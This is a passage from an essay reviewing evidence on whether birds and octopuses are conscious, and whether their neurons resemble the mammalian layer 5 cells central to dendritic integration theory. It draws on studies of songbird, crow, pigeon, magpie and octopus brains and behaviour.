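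To examine ancestry and function separately, Colquitt and colleagues divided the genes into two groups. The first group contains the genes for transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. Transcription factors help determine what kind of cell a young neuron becomes, and their pattern of expression may change slowly in evolution. The second group contains all the other genes, including those for the parts a neuron uses to function, such as ion channels.

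The closest match for the song neurons depended on which set of genes was compared. In transcription factors, they were more like neurons of the ventral pallium, such as those in the areas for smell and in the amygdala, but in the other genes they were most like pyramidal neurons of the mammalian cortex. Mouse neurons did not show this difference. The song neurons also resembled neurons in a turtle's dorsal ventricular ridge more closely than those in its cortex. Colquitt and colleagues infer that the bird's ridge is not homologous to the mammalian cortex as a region, although it contains cells with similar molecular parts. They leave open whether an ancestor of birds and mammals already had such cells or they evolved twice.

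For DIT, a neuron's channels and receptors matter more than its ancestry, because calcium spikes depend on them. So the same data that count against homology give some support to a functional match. The support is weak because two neurons could use most of the same genes and still differ in the few channels that make a calcium spike possible. They could also have the same channels in different parts of their dendrites, which this kind of sequencing wouldn't reveal.

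In 2025 *Science* published three further studies of the bird pallium. In one, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reasoned that homologous neurons should come from the same embryonic region and follow a similar developmental programme. To find out when each neuron forms, they injected chick embryos at three ages with a substance that dividing cells build into their DNA. The substance stays in the neurons formed at that time, so they could later see where those neurons had settled.

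In the mouse's cortical circuit, the long-range output neurons form first and those of layers 2 and 3 form last. In the chick's ridge, the input neurons form first. In its hyperpallium, neurons for all three stations form together, and when a neuron forms doesn't predict its function. The researchers also compared gene activity in more than 3,000 early-formed neurons from each species. When they grouped the cells by similarity, four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons did. They conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged.

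This is good evidence against a simple correspondence between bird clusters and cortical layers, but weaker evidence about layer 5 neurons in particular. The comparison of gene activity covered only early-formed neurons, and the method couldn't show where each cell's axon went. If the first neurons to form have different functions in chicks and mice, some of the difference in gene activity may reflect those functions.

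The other two studies agree that birds and mammals have similar inhibitory neurons. Hecker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, found that the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active are very similar in these neurons. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mice and reptiles. Some inhibitory neurons in mammals act directly on the apical dendrites of pyramidal cells. Birds may therefore have inherited some of the cell types that control layer 5 neurons in mammals, whether or not they have layer 5 neurons themselves.

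Zaremba and colleagues and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues both found that excitatory neurons in the bird mesopallium have gene expression similar to that of neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. But the mesopallium is not an output region, so these are not the neurons that anatomists matched with layer 5 by their wiring.

Zaremba and colleagues also found that neurons in the hyperpallium and nidopallium become more alike late in development, even though they come from different regions of the embryo. This weakens the inference that cells with separate origins work differently in the adult. It doesn't weaken the inference about ancestry, since one would expect cells with separate histories to converge late.

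These studies make it unlikely that neurons in the arcopallium share an evolutionary origin with layer 5 neurons. The hyperpallium is a better candidate because it grows from the same region as the cortex and has its own output neurons. The main objection is that its neurons develop in a different order, but Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that output neurons form first in the upper part of a gecko's pallium, as they do in mice. If the common ancestor of birds, geckos and mice formed its neurons in this order, the ancestors of birds could have kept the cells but later changed the timing. The gecko results come from only eight embryos, too few for statistics, so this remains a possibility to test.

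### Whether any bird neuron has two compartments

Researchers can use genes and embryos to decide which cells to examine, but they have to record from a neuron to learn whether it has two compartments joined by a calcium spike. Some of the most relevant recordings in birds come from an experiment on the timing of birdsong.

A zebra finch repeats the same short sequence of sounds when it sings. Each HVC neuron that projects to RA fires at most one burst of spikes per sequence, always at the same moment. To find out what sets that moment, Long, Jin and Fee (2010), in *Support for a synaptic chain model of neuronal sequence generation*, recorded the voltage inside these neurons while the birds moved about and sang. The voltage stayed flat until 5 to 10 milliseconds before the burst and then jumped, whereas a slow build-up would have appeared as an earlier climb. Injecting current into a cell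 changed the number of spikes but shifted the burst by only a few milliseconds. These results suggest that the neurons fire in a chain, with each group triggering the next.

Underneath each burst, the voltage rose for about 10 milliseconds, which the researchers thought resembled the calcium spikes in mammalian dendrites. They tested whether calcium caused the rise by filling HVC neurons in brain slices with a drug that blocks some potassium channels and the sodium channels behind ordinary spikes. In all 23 cells tested, enough current then set off a single large, all-or-none event. Blocking calcium channels abolished it.

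The researchers also recorded from sleeping finches, whose HVC neurons produce bursts similar to those during song. A drug that blocks one type of calcium channel lengthened the average time between bursts from 18 seconds to almost three minutes. A drug that enhances the same channels shortened it to two seconds. So at least one kind of bird neuron probably uses calcium spikes to produce bursts. These bursts contain about four spikes, similar to those of a layer 5 neuron.

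But this only partly resembles DIT's mechanism. Long and colleagues recorded at the cell body, so they could only infer that the event begins in the dendrites. The event is also much briefer than the calcium spike of a layer 5 neuron. Most importantly, the experiment doesn't show that the cell needs two streams of input. A strong volley from the preceding group of neurons seems to be enough. The calcium spike could help the bird sing by making the chain of neurons more reliable, without integrating anything in DIT's sense.

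The HVC neurons that have the calcium spike, those projecting to RA, are most similar in gene activity to neurons of layers 2 and 3, as Colquitt and colleagues later found. RA's own neurons resemble layer 5 cells but appear to lack the spike, since they did not produce the all-or-none event when Long and colleagues gave them the same drug. This mismatch is less of a problem for apical amplification theory, which is not restricted to layer 5.

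The negative result in RA is not decisive, because an electrode at the cell body can miss an event far out on a dendrite, and cells in a slice are cut off from most of their usual inputs. But the result shows that a neuron can share much of layer 5's pattern of gene activity without any sign of the property that DIT depends on.

Turtles also offer a clue, because they are more closely related to birds than to mammals and have a simple three-layered cortex with pyramidal neurons. Larkum and colleagues studied these neurons in slices in *Dendritic properties of turtle pyramidal neurons* (2008), recording electrically and imaging calcium in the cell body, axon and dendrites. When the cell body fired, the spike travelled back through the dendrites at high amplitude and let calcium in everywhere they looked. Stimulating a dendrite directly could start a fast sodium spike there, but they found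 no indication that the dendrites could produce a calcium spike.

Turtles have several parts of the mammalian mechanism. Spikes travel back into their neurons' dendrites, which contain calcium channels. In some cells, input also activated metabotropic glutamate receptors, which triggered the release of calcium from stores inside the cell. The "switch" that Suzuki and Aru propose also consists of metabotropic receptors, but calcium release doesn't show that the receptors couple two compartments of a turtle neuron.

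Larkum and colleagues conclude that the features turtles share with mammals are ancient. The calcium spike, which turtles lack, may have evolved in the ancestors of mammals after they separated from those of reptiles and birds, or turtles may have lost it. If it evolved only in the mammalian line, the calcium spikes in a finch's HVC evolved separately. Any two-compartment mechanism in birds would then be convergent, even if it occurred in a homologous cell.

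Neither study examined the neurons most relevant to the crow experiments, which are in the NCL, or those most relevant to the argument from ancestry, which are in the apical part of the hyperpallium. Long and colleagues also did not record directly from a dendrite, which would be necessary to show that one part of a bird neuron can be active while another is not.

### Whether the thalamus could act as a gate

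A bird neuron with two compartments would meet only part of DIT's description, because the theory also needs the higher-order thalamus to control the coupling between them. Birds have at least part of a loop through the thalamus. Colquitt and colleagues note that RA projects to the thalamus, among other places, and that HVC receives input from a thalamic area called nucleus uvaeformis. HVC drives RA. If the thalamic area that receives input from RA is connected to nucleus uvaeformis, signals that leave the pallium can return to it.

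In the three-station circuit, however, signals from the thalamus arrive at input neurons and reach the output neurons only through other cells, whereas in DIT the thalamus acts on the output neurons directly. A bird's thalamus could stop activity from spreading by not driving the input neurons. This would be a kind of gate, but it would not change the coupling within each neuron.

*Auditory synapses to song premotor neurons are gated off during vocalization* reports that certain song neurons in the zebra finch are cut off from auditory signals while the bird sings. A bird's brain can therefore block one input to an area while the area keeps working. But a circuit could do this at its synapses, without any neuron having separable compartments. In Suzuki and Larkum's anaesthetized mice, the signal instead faded inside the neuron itself.

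The natural way to look for a gate in a crow would be to repeat that experiment, including the step of silencing parts of the thalamus. But the mouse experiment took advantage of the cortex's layers. The tips of the apical dendrites lie together near the surface, so light can reach them without hitting the cell bodies below. In a cluster such as the NCL, one neuron's dendrites probably lie among its neighbours' cell bodies, so a beam of light would excite both. Researchers would have to target the dendrites of single cells.

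## Evidence that crows and other birds are conscious

Researchers can look for signs of consciousness in birds without first settling whether bird neurons have two compartments, because a bird could be conscious either way. The most direct evidence comes from two carrion crows. For *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) recorded from neurons in the NCL while the crows signalled whether they had seen a faint square on a screen. The activity of some neurons matched the crow's answer rather than what was on the screen, and Nieder and colleagues argue that this is "an empirical marker of avian consciousness".

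### One trial of the crow experiment

Wagener and Nieder (2024), in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, reanalysed the same recordings and describe the procedure in detail. The crow sits on a perch in a dark chamber, facing a screen. When a small white cross appears, the crow starts a trial by moving its head into position, where a light barrier detects any later movement. The screen goes black for 0.6 seconds. On half the trials a grey square then appears for 0.3 seconds, and on the other half the screen stays black. After another 2.5 seconds of darkness a red or blue cue appears, and its colour determines the correct answer:

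| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| There was a grey square | Nod | Hold still |
| There was no grey square | Hold still | Nod |

A correct answer earns the crow birdseed or a mealworm.

The grey square comes in five brightnesses. The crows almost always detected the brightest two, but some of the time missed the faintest two, detecting them only about half the time. These faint trials are the most informative, because the crow sometimes sees a square and sometimes misses an identical one. If a neuron fires differently in the two cases, the picture on the screen can't explain the difference.

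The late cue makes it possible to distinguish neural activity related to what the crow saw from preparation for its response. "Seen" calls for a nod on half the trials and for stillness on the other half, and the crow can't know which until the cue appears. Activity before the cue therefore can't be preparation for a particular movement. If the crow always nodded for "seen" and held still for "not seen", a neuron that fired more on "seen" trials might only be preparing the nod.

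The neural activity during the delay could still be part of a conditional plan. A crow could prepare to nod at a red cue if it has seen the square, and at a blue cue if it hasn't. Neurons encoding such a plan would fire differently on "seen" and "not seen" trials throughout the delay.

### What the neurons did

The two crows completed about 41,000 trials in 78 sessions, and the electrodes recorded 480 neurons. Wagener and Nieder first looked for neurons that fired differently when the crow detected a bright square and when it correctly reported an empty screen. They found 262. Of these, 155 differed while the square was on the screen and 165 during the delay, with some in both groups.

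They then tested whether the activity of these neurons also differed between seen and missed squares on the faint trials. It did for 21 neurons in the first group (14%) and 47 in the delay group (28%). Only about 5% would pass this test by chance, so the effect is real, but at most 68 of the 480 neurons matched the crow's answer.

Each of these neurons was also an unreliable guide to the crow's answer. Given one faint trial on which the crow saw the square and one on which it missed it, someone using a single neuron's firing during the delay to guess which was which would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Wagener and Nieder had selected the neurons for showing a difference on these trials.

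False alarms, in which the crow reported a square after an empty screen, are a more independent check because they played no part in selecting the neurons. If the neurons reflect what the crow seems to see, they should behave on false alarms as they do when a square is there. They did so only slightly. The same guessing game, now between false alarms and correct reports of an empty screen, would succeed 54% to 56% of the time, though these figures are rough because the crows made few false alarms.

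Early in a trial, the neurons' activity mainly reflected how bright the square was. By the end of the delay, the information about brightness had vanished, while information about the crow's answer was increasing. Wagener and Nieder also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, to tell seen from missed squares on the faint trials, then tested it on trials with a bright square or an empty screen. It sorted these best just after the square and again late in the delay, so the neurons' activity when the crow saw a faint square resembled their activity when it saw a bright one.

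The main new finding of the reanalysis is that the crow's brain seems to actively represent the absence of a stimulus. Of the 47 neurons that matched the answer during the delay, 19 fired more when the crow reported a square and 28 fired more when it reported none. Researchers had generally assumed that neurons signal the presence of a stimulus by firing and that its absence corresponds to their resting state.

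This is less clear for the period when the square was on the screen. In that period, 17 neurons counted as "no" cells and only three as "yes" cells. Most of these "no" cells fired below their resting rate when the crow saw a square, so they were not necessarily signalling that there was no square.

Wagener and Nieder suggest that the crows acquired the signal for absence through training, because answering "nothing" could earn them food. This explanation is sensible, but it makes the signal look less like an experience. A wild crow that overlooks a beetle presumably doesn't experience the beetle's absence. The trained crows had to report an empty screen, so they needed some way to remember that answer, whether or not the empty screen felt like anything to them.

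### Whether the activity reflects experience

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, accepts that the neurons predict the crows' answers but denies that this is evidence of experience. Crows sometimes answer "seen" and sometimes "not seen" to equally faint squares. The brain produces these answers, so something in it must differ between them. This would also be true of an animal that decided without feeling anything.

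Gutfreund's objection is serious, because the crows' success at the task already implies much of what the electrodes recorded. A crow that answers correctly after 2.5 seconds of darkness must have kept some record of what was on the screen. The recordings show where part of that record is and how it develops. But someone who doubts that the behaviour is a sign of experience has little reason to change their mind on learning which neurons produce it.

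Later work on the NCL makes it more plausible that this activity reflects the crow's decision. Schmidbauer (2026), in *Neurons in the crow NCL accumulate evidence during rapid decision-making*, trained crows to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The neurons' firing depended on how strong the motion was and reached about the same level each time the crow began to respond. It also predicted the crow's choice when the dots moved at random and there was no correct answer. We would therefore expect to find neurons in this area that follow the crow's answer rather than the stimulus whenever it makes a decision.

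Several studies have found that the NCL also holds information in working memory, the short-term store for things an animal is about to use. One of them, *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows*, reports that neurons there encode colours and locations. When a signal showed the crows in advance which location would matter, they seem to have remembered only the colour there, although they can remember three colours at once.

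The timing in the 2020 experiment also fits memory better than experience. A crow presumably sees the square while it is on the screen or very soon afterwards, yet the share of neurons that matched the answer was twice as high in the delay. In the "no" cells, information about the answer faded during the first half of the delay and came back as the cue approached. The crow needs to remember its answer at that point, whereas it would be odd for the experience of a brief flash to return two seconds later. Some activity does come early enough to accompany seeing, since the "yes" cells began to respond to a bright square after 179 milliseconds on average.

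Defenders of the experiment can reply that the crows' performance could reflect both memory and consciousness. Wagener and Nieder treat robust working memory and voluntary attention as signs of conscious experience. When people can hold information in mind and use it flexibly, they are usually aware of it. Gutfreund points to evidence that people can also keep information in working memory without awareness, so the link is not strict. It could still be strong enough to make the crows' performance some evidence of consciousness.

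Gutfreund also worries that if a neural difference between two choices were enough to show consciousness, every active animal would count as conscious, since all animals make choices that depend on noisy senses and their own internal state. This objection is unfair because the crow experiment involved more than a choice. The crows had to keep what they had seen separate from any one movement and apply a rule that changed from trial to trial. As Gutfreund acknowledges, not all animals can learn such rules. A marker that required this flexibility would therefore exclude many animals, possibly including some conscious ones.

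Nieder and colleagues define sensory consciousness as the ability to have subjective experience that the animal can access and report, but their task measures only the access and the report, not the experience. Gutfreund notes that they admit it is unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness. Nieder was less guarded in a press announcement, *Researchers show conscious processes in birds' brains for the first time* (2020), saying that conscious experience "can be realized in differently structured brains".

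Güntürkün (2021) suggests in *The conscious crow* that consciousness in its most basic form may be a rather mundane process that lets an animal keep track of what currently matters. If so, a crow that keeps the square in mind is conscious in a simple way. But keeping track of something is a form of access to information, so Gutfreund could accept that crows do it and still ask whether it feels like anything to them.

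The experiment was also small. It used two hand-raised young males from the institute's own breeding facility, with electrodes in one part of the NCL on the left side of the brain. Two birds can be enough to establish that crows have such neurons, as long as both show the effect, but not that pigeons or chickens have them. The researchers also did not switch the neurons off. If a crow with these neurons switched off could still react to the square but could not remember it until the cue, that would suggest that the NCL stores the answer and that the seeing happens elsewhere.

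### How the monkey evidence compares

Most of these objections apply equally to experiments on monkeys, which have a cortex and layer 5 pyramidal neurons. The crow task is modelled on tasks used to study awareness in monkeys. Wagener and Nieder cite an earlier experiment, by Merten and Nieder, in which neurons in the prefrontal cortex of macaques also signalled that there was no stimulus, mainly in the delay after a missed stimulus. A sceptic could therefore attribute this activity, too, to memory or a decision.

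Gutfreund makes the comparison directly when criticising a macaque study by Ben-Haim and colleagues. In the study, a square flashed on one side of a screen, and then a target appeared on the other. When the square stayed on for 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to look away from it, towards where the target would appear. When it lasted only 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People behaved the same way, and reported seeing the long flash but not the short one.

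Gutfreund calls the inference from people to monkeys circular because it assumes that an animal that responds like a person also feels like one, but "circular" seems too strong. In people, a flash has opposite effects depending on whether they are aware of it, and finding both effects in monkeys is some reason to think that awareness makes the difference in monkeys too. This evidence is not conclusive, because a longer flash is also a stronger signal. The crow experiment lacks even this contrast, because it doesn't establish that a missed square affects the crow's behaviour at all. Repeating the macaque experiment with crows would be a good way to find out whether they have something like unconscious perception.

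The monkey evidence is also better because some experiments did not require the animal to report anything. Carter, van Swinderen and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual rivalry across animal species*, describe studies of macaques looking at images that people see in two alternating ways. Some of the macaques had learned to indicate which version they saw, but in other studies researchers inferred it from eye movements that go with each version. Wagener and Nieder cite recordings in which activity in the prefrontal cortex followed these changes even though the monkeys gave no report, which makes it less likely that the activity was merely a stored answer. Comparable recordings from crows would address the most specific part of Gutfreund's objection, although researchers cannot observe a monkey's experience directly any more than a crow's.

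Pereira and colleagues reported a similar finding in people, recording from neurons in the parietal cortex of patients with epilepsy who were trying to detect weak vibrations. According to Wagener and Nieder, some of the neurons fired more when the patient missed a vibration than when they felt it. The patients could say what they had felt, so at least in people, the activity of neurons like the crows' "yes" and "no" cells accompanies real differences in experience, though these neurons may still be involved in deciding what to say.

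### The fit with workspace and recurrent processing theories

Someone who accepts a theory of human consciousness can ask whether a crow's brain does what that theory requires. Global neuronal workspace theory predicts a first stage of unconscious activity in specialised areas and a second stage, ignition, after which the activity can outlast the stimulus. The crow recordings match this outline, since early activity reflects the stimulus's brightness and later activity reflects the crow's answer. Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) describe the first stage as unconscious detection and the second as conscious perception in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, but they assume from the start that corvids are conscious.

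The theory also requires a central set of well-connected areas. Güntürkün reports that the bird pallium has such a core and that the NCL is its largest hub. The map of connections comes from pigeons and the recordings come from crows, so the argument depends on the two brains having similar connections.

The "no" cells are harder for the theory to explain. An absent square provides no energy to trigger ignition, so Wagener and Nieder propose that some internal process excites these cells, but they don't specify its mechanism. A more basic problem is that ignition is supposed to spread across the brain, and the electrodes were in only one area. Maldarelli and Güntürkün write that if the theory is right, the bird's visual areas should respond whether or not it consciously sees the stimulus, and the NCL should respond only when it does.

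Recurrent processing theory gives the NCL a smaller role. On this theory, feedback within the visual areas is enough for a basic experience, and activity in areas like the NCL adds the ability to remember and report it. If so, a crow might have seen some of the faint squares that it reported as absent, and researchers would have to look outside the NCL for the experience itself. Birds have the necessary feedback connections, but Maldarelli and Güntürkün point out that researchers would have to switch the feedback on and off to learn what it contributes.

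Researchers have not yet made the measurements needed to apply integrated information theory. Its proponents would regard the NCL activity as part of performing the task unless researchers also showed that the area integrates information to a high degree. The crow data are therefore compatible with all three theories, and researchers can't use them to decide between the theories.

### Ambiguous motion in pigeons

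Some images can be seen in two ways, and people who look at one for long enough see it switch back and forth. Since the image stays the same, the change must come from the viewer. Vetter, Haynes and Pfaff (2000) found signs of such switching in pigeons, and *Horizontal-vertical preferences in human and pigeon visual fields* (Vetter, Averbeck and Stadler, 2006) followed up their study.

The display has four lights at the corners of an imaginary rectangle. The two lights on one diagonal flash together, then the two on the other. People see two dots jumping either sideways or up and down, and what they see switches every so often.

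Vetter and colleagues trained five pigeons on unambiguous displays, rewarding them for pecking one side of a key for horizontal motion and the other for vertical motion. Once the birds were right 90% of the time, they saw the ambiguous display for two minutes at a time. All five switched between the two sides.

Random pecking would also produce switches, so the researchers varied the spacing of the lights. People are more likely to see motion across the shorter gap, and the pigeons' responses showed the same pattern. When the lights were far apart horizontally, each bird's "horizontal" periods were shorter on average than its "vertical" ones. When the lights were close together horizontally, the "horizontal" periods were 1.3 to 4.3 times as long. Unlike people, who tend to favour vertical motion when the lights form a square, the pigeons had no clear preference for it.

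This rules out purely random pecking, but it doesn't quite establish that what the pigeons saw kept changing. They received no food during the ambiguous display, and a hungry pigeon that gets none from pecking one side of a key may well try the other. The spacing could then affect how long the bird stayed on each side without causing the switches.

Even genuine switching would be weak evidence of experience. Carter and colleagues review experiments in which fruit flies alternate between two competing patterns, and their brain activity changes to match. Either switching is a sign of consciousness in flies too, or a brain can settle on one interpretation at a time without being conscious of it.

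### Mirrors

Mirror tests concern self-recognition, a more specific ability than having experiences. In the standard version, researchers mark a spot on the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror, then watch whether it uses the mirror to examine or remove the mark.

Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008), in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, tested five magpies with a coloured mark on their black throat feathers. Two of them, Gerti and Goldie, scratched or pecked at the mark significantly more when it was coloured and they had a mirror. They rarely did so with a black mark or without a mirror, and they stopped once they had removed the mark. Prior and colleagues note that many chimpanzees also fail the test, and they say the result does not demonstrate human-like self-consciousness.

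Later studies have mostly not supported the finding. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014), in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, used the same design with jackdaws and questioned whether stickers are suitable marks for birds. *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* reports that later studies failed to replicate the early claims about corvids, and lists ravens, keas and carrion crows among the birds with negative results. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* names only Indian house crows, besides magpies, as having passed. Pigeons have pecked at marks on their own bodies, but only after researchers rewarded them for it.

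Some birds that fail the test still treat their reflection differently from another bird. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe an experiment with roosters, which warn other chickens about predators but stay silent when alone. When the shadow of a bird of prey passed overhead, the roosters warned a companion behind glass but not their own reflection. Pigeons competing for food were also more agitated by a rival behind a transparent panel than by their own image. These results suggest that the birds don't mistake their reflection for an ordinary companion or rival, though they may not recognise it as themselves.

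Failing a mirror test is weak evidence that an animal lacks experiences. Maldarelli and Güntürkün mention a study in which only two of 82 Kenyan children, aged between one and a half and six, passed the mark test, and nobody would conclude that the other 80 felt nothing. The carrion crow's failure likewise does not undermine the recordings from the NCL, because a crow doesn't need to recognise itself to see a square.

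### The missing tests

Maldarelli and Güntürkün identify three important methods from research on people that nobody had yet tried on birds. The first is binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the viewer sees the two images alternately. In flash suppression, an image shown to one eye disappears when another image flashes in front of the other eye. Repeated flashes can keep it invisible for minutes. These methods can hide an image that would otherwise be easy to see, whereas the crows missed squares that were barely visible.

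Birds may be awkward subjects for these tests. Veit and colleagues explain that because birds' eyes point sideways, each eye mostly has its own view, with only a small overlap. A bird's brain deals with different images from its two eyes all the time, and might not treat them as conflicting. According to *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (2026), it is also still unknown whether binocular rivalry occurs in rodents, the animals that provide most of the evidence for DIT.

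The third method is the perturbational complexity index, which measures the complexity of the brain's response to a direct pulse. Researchers have used it on rodents, and Maldarelli and Güntürkün propose using it to compare birds that are awake, in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. This test would avoid many of the problems with the crow experiment, because the bird would not have to learn, remember or decide anything. A value taken from human patients might not mean the same thing in a bird's brain, where neurons are grouped in clusters. But if the index fell in sleeping and anaesthetised birds as it does in people, that would be evidence that the two kinds of brain lose consciousness in a similar way.

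### Why the crow data do not test dendritic coupling

Even if crows are conscious, the NCL recordings don't show how their neurons produce consciousness, because the electrodes detected only spikes. A neuron might fire more on "seen" trials because a signal in distant dendrites reached the cell body, or because it received more input close to the cell body. The spikes could look the same in both cases. Takahashi and colleagues could connect detection with dendrites in mice because they measured calcium in the dendrites.

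One possible trace of coupling in a neuron's output is the burst that a calcium spike causes. But Wagener and Nieder counted spikes over periods of 50 milliseconds or more, which is too long to distinguish such a burst from a few unrelated spikes. The original recordings are in the institute's archive, so someone could check whether the neurons fired more bursts when a crow saw the square. More bursts would suggest coupling but not prove it, since neurons also produce bursts in other ways, as the songbird recordings show.

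The experiment also compared seeing with not seeing in crows that were awake throughout, while the best evidence for DIT compares waking with anaesthesia. The researchers anaesthetised the crows once, to implant the electrodes, using ketamine and xylazine, a mixture that decouples layer 5 neurons in mice. Crows have no layer 5, so the mixture must be able to produce anaesthesia without acting on those cells. It may have a similar effect on other neurons in the crow's brain, or it may work in another way.

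## Evidence from octopuses and other cephalopods

Octopuses could not have inherited a version of the layer 5 pyramidal neuron, as crows might have. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived over 560 million years ago, according to LSE's *Cephalopod Cognition and Sentience* (2025). Cephalopods have neither a pallium, where such a cell could be, nor a thalamus, which controls the cell's coupling according to DIT. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the octopus as an example in arguing for multiple realizability.

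Cephalopods also evolved their large brains separately. In *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman compared 17 animal lineages and found complex brains and cognition in only three: vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods, the group that includes insects. If octopuses are conscious, either consciousness evolved more than once or it goes back to an ancestor whose nervous system was probably very simple.

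But the same evolutionary distance makes it harder to find out whether octopuses are conscious. Researchers recorded from the crow's NCL because they had reasons to compare it with the prefrontal cortex. They know much less about where to look in an octopus's brain, so most of the evidence comes from behaviour, and much of it concerns pain.

### The brain and the arms

An octopus's brain surrounds its oesophagus. Schnell, Browning and colleagues estimate in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that it contains about 170 million neurons, with 130 million in the optic lobes and 40 million in the central brain. The nerve cords of the arms contain about 300 million more, or nearly 40 million per arm, which is almost as many as in the central brain.

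Only about 140,000 nerve fibres carry sensory signals from the arms to the central brain. The arms therefore process much of the information themselves and pass on a condensed version.

The lower part of the central brain mainly controls movement, and the upper part includes centres for learning and memory. The largest of these is the vertical lobe, with about 25 million neurons. Some anatomists compare the functions of the vertical lobe and the neighbouring frontal lobes to those of the mammalian cortex, hippocampus and amygdala, although the structures have no common origin.

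If octopuses are conscious, the vertical lobe may not be the part of the brain responsible. Damage to it impairs long-term learning, such as learning to tell two shapes apart, but other survival behaviours seem unaffected. People with damage to the hippocampus also have trouble forming memories, yet they are still conscious.

*Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* (2022) reports that gene activity in some of the lobe's cells resembles that in neurons of the fruit fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning. These neurons are the closest known match for those cells. The two structures may have a common origin. If so, octopuses and insects might not be fully independent examples of how a brain without a cortex can work.

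### How octopus neurons combine signals

In *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023) cut a tiny block of the octopus's vertical lobe into 892 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced 516 cell processes through the images. The lobe's main input comes from about 1.8 million axons that carry sensory information, much of it visual, from the superior frontal lobe. These axons connect to two types of cell.

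About 89% of the cells in the lobe, or some 22 million, are simple amacrine cells. Each has one unbranched fibre and receives a signal from just one axon. Earlier recordings indicate that these cells don't fire spikes and that their output rises in proportion to their input. Unlike a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a simple cell has no second stream of input to combine with the first. Bidel and colleagues suggest that the cell stores a memory, because the connection from the axon to the cell strengthens with use.

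The complex amacrine cells are much rarer, numbering around 400,000, but they do combine signals. Their branching dendrites receive dozens to hundreds of inputs from the incoming axons and the simple cells. They also receive input from another set of fibres, which earlier anatomists speculated might carry pain signals. Complex cells probably inhibit the lobe's output neurons, which would keep the output stable when overall activity rises.

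Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, that different kinds of input to the complex cells cluster in separate zones. A complex cell could therefore receive visual signals on some branches and pain signals on others. This slightly resembles the separation between apical and basal dendrites, but Bidel and colleagues think that the cell adds up its inputs and starts its spikes at a single site, where the dendrites meet the axon. The cell would therefore lack the second spiking zone that DIT depends on. They infer the single site from the thickness of the fibres and from other invertebrate neurons, so confirming it would require recording from a complex cell.

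The lobe's output neurons also combine signals. Bidel and colleagues found inputs from 160 simple cells and six complex cells on one stretch of dendrite less than a tenth of a millimetre long. If the complex cells are inhibitory, the output neuron in effect subtracts general activity from a specific signal. In DIT, feedback instead amplifies the signal.

The traced part of the vertical lobe also lacks the loops that are important in DIT. Signals pass through it in one direction, except at a few connections between fibres that probably adjust the activity of other cells. This is evidence against a DIT-like mechanism within the lobe, but not elsewhere in the brain. The output neurons send their axons out of the lobe, so signals could return through other regions. Chemicals that spread between cells could also carry feedback that a wiring diagram doesn't show.

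### An experiment on pain

Robyn Crook published the best-known experiment on octopus pain in 2021. Her subjects were Bock's pygmy octopuses, and the design comes from tests of pain in rats and mice. One group went through these steps:

1. Each octopus explored a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other, and Crook noted which it preferred.
2. The next day, Crook sedated the octopus and injected dilute acetic acid into one arm. Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* reports her comparison with squirting lemon juice on a paper cut.
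3. Once the octopus had recovered from the sedation, Crook confined it to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes.
4. She then injected the same arm with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and confined the octopus to the other chamber for 20 minutes.
5. Later that day, the octopus could choose between the chambers again.

The other groups received acid without lidocaine, salt water alone, or salt water followed by lidocaine. Each group had seven or eight animals. Octopuses that received only acid avoided the chamber they had originally preferred. Those that received acid and then lidocaine came to prefer the chamber they had been in after the lidocaine. The two salt water groups did not change their preferences, so lidocaine doesn't seem to attract uninjured octopuses.

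The octopuses also groomed the site of the acid injection with their beaks and stripped away some of the skin. Octopuses groom crushed, pinched and cut skin too, but they don't strip it. Schnell and colleagues suggest that stripping may help to release venom after a sting. If so, an octopus may represent the kind of injury as well as its location.

Finally, Crook recorded from the nerves between the arms and the brain in dissected tissue. Acid caused prolonged activity in these nerves, and lidocaine silenced it. A lasting signal about the injury can therefore leave the arm, but these recordings don't show that it reaches any particular part of the brain or causes an experience there.

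Crook injected the octopus outside the chamber, while it was sedated, so it did not associate the chamber with the needle. It must have associated the chamber with some state that continued while it was inside. Crook takes this state to be pain. But it could be the nerve activity she recorded, if an octopus can learn, without feeling anything, to avoid a place where such signals arrive. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, point out that animals may avoid things because of fear, learning, reflexes or the detection of harm, so avoidance alone does not establish pain.

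Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment had no group that received acid followed by salt water instead of lidocaine. An octopus that had learned to avoid the acid chamber might have spent more time in the other one even if the lidocaine had not helped. The experiment is therefore good evidence that octopuses learn to avoid a place where they were injured, but weaker evidence that they value pain relief.

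### The eight criteria

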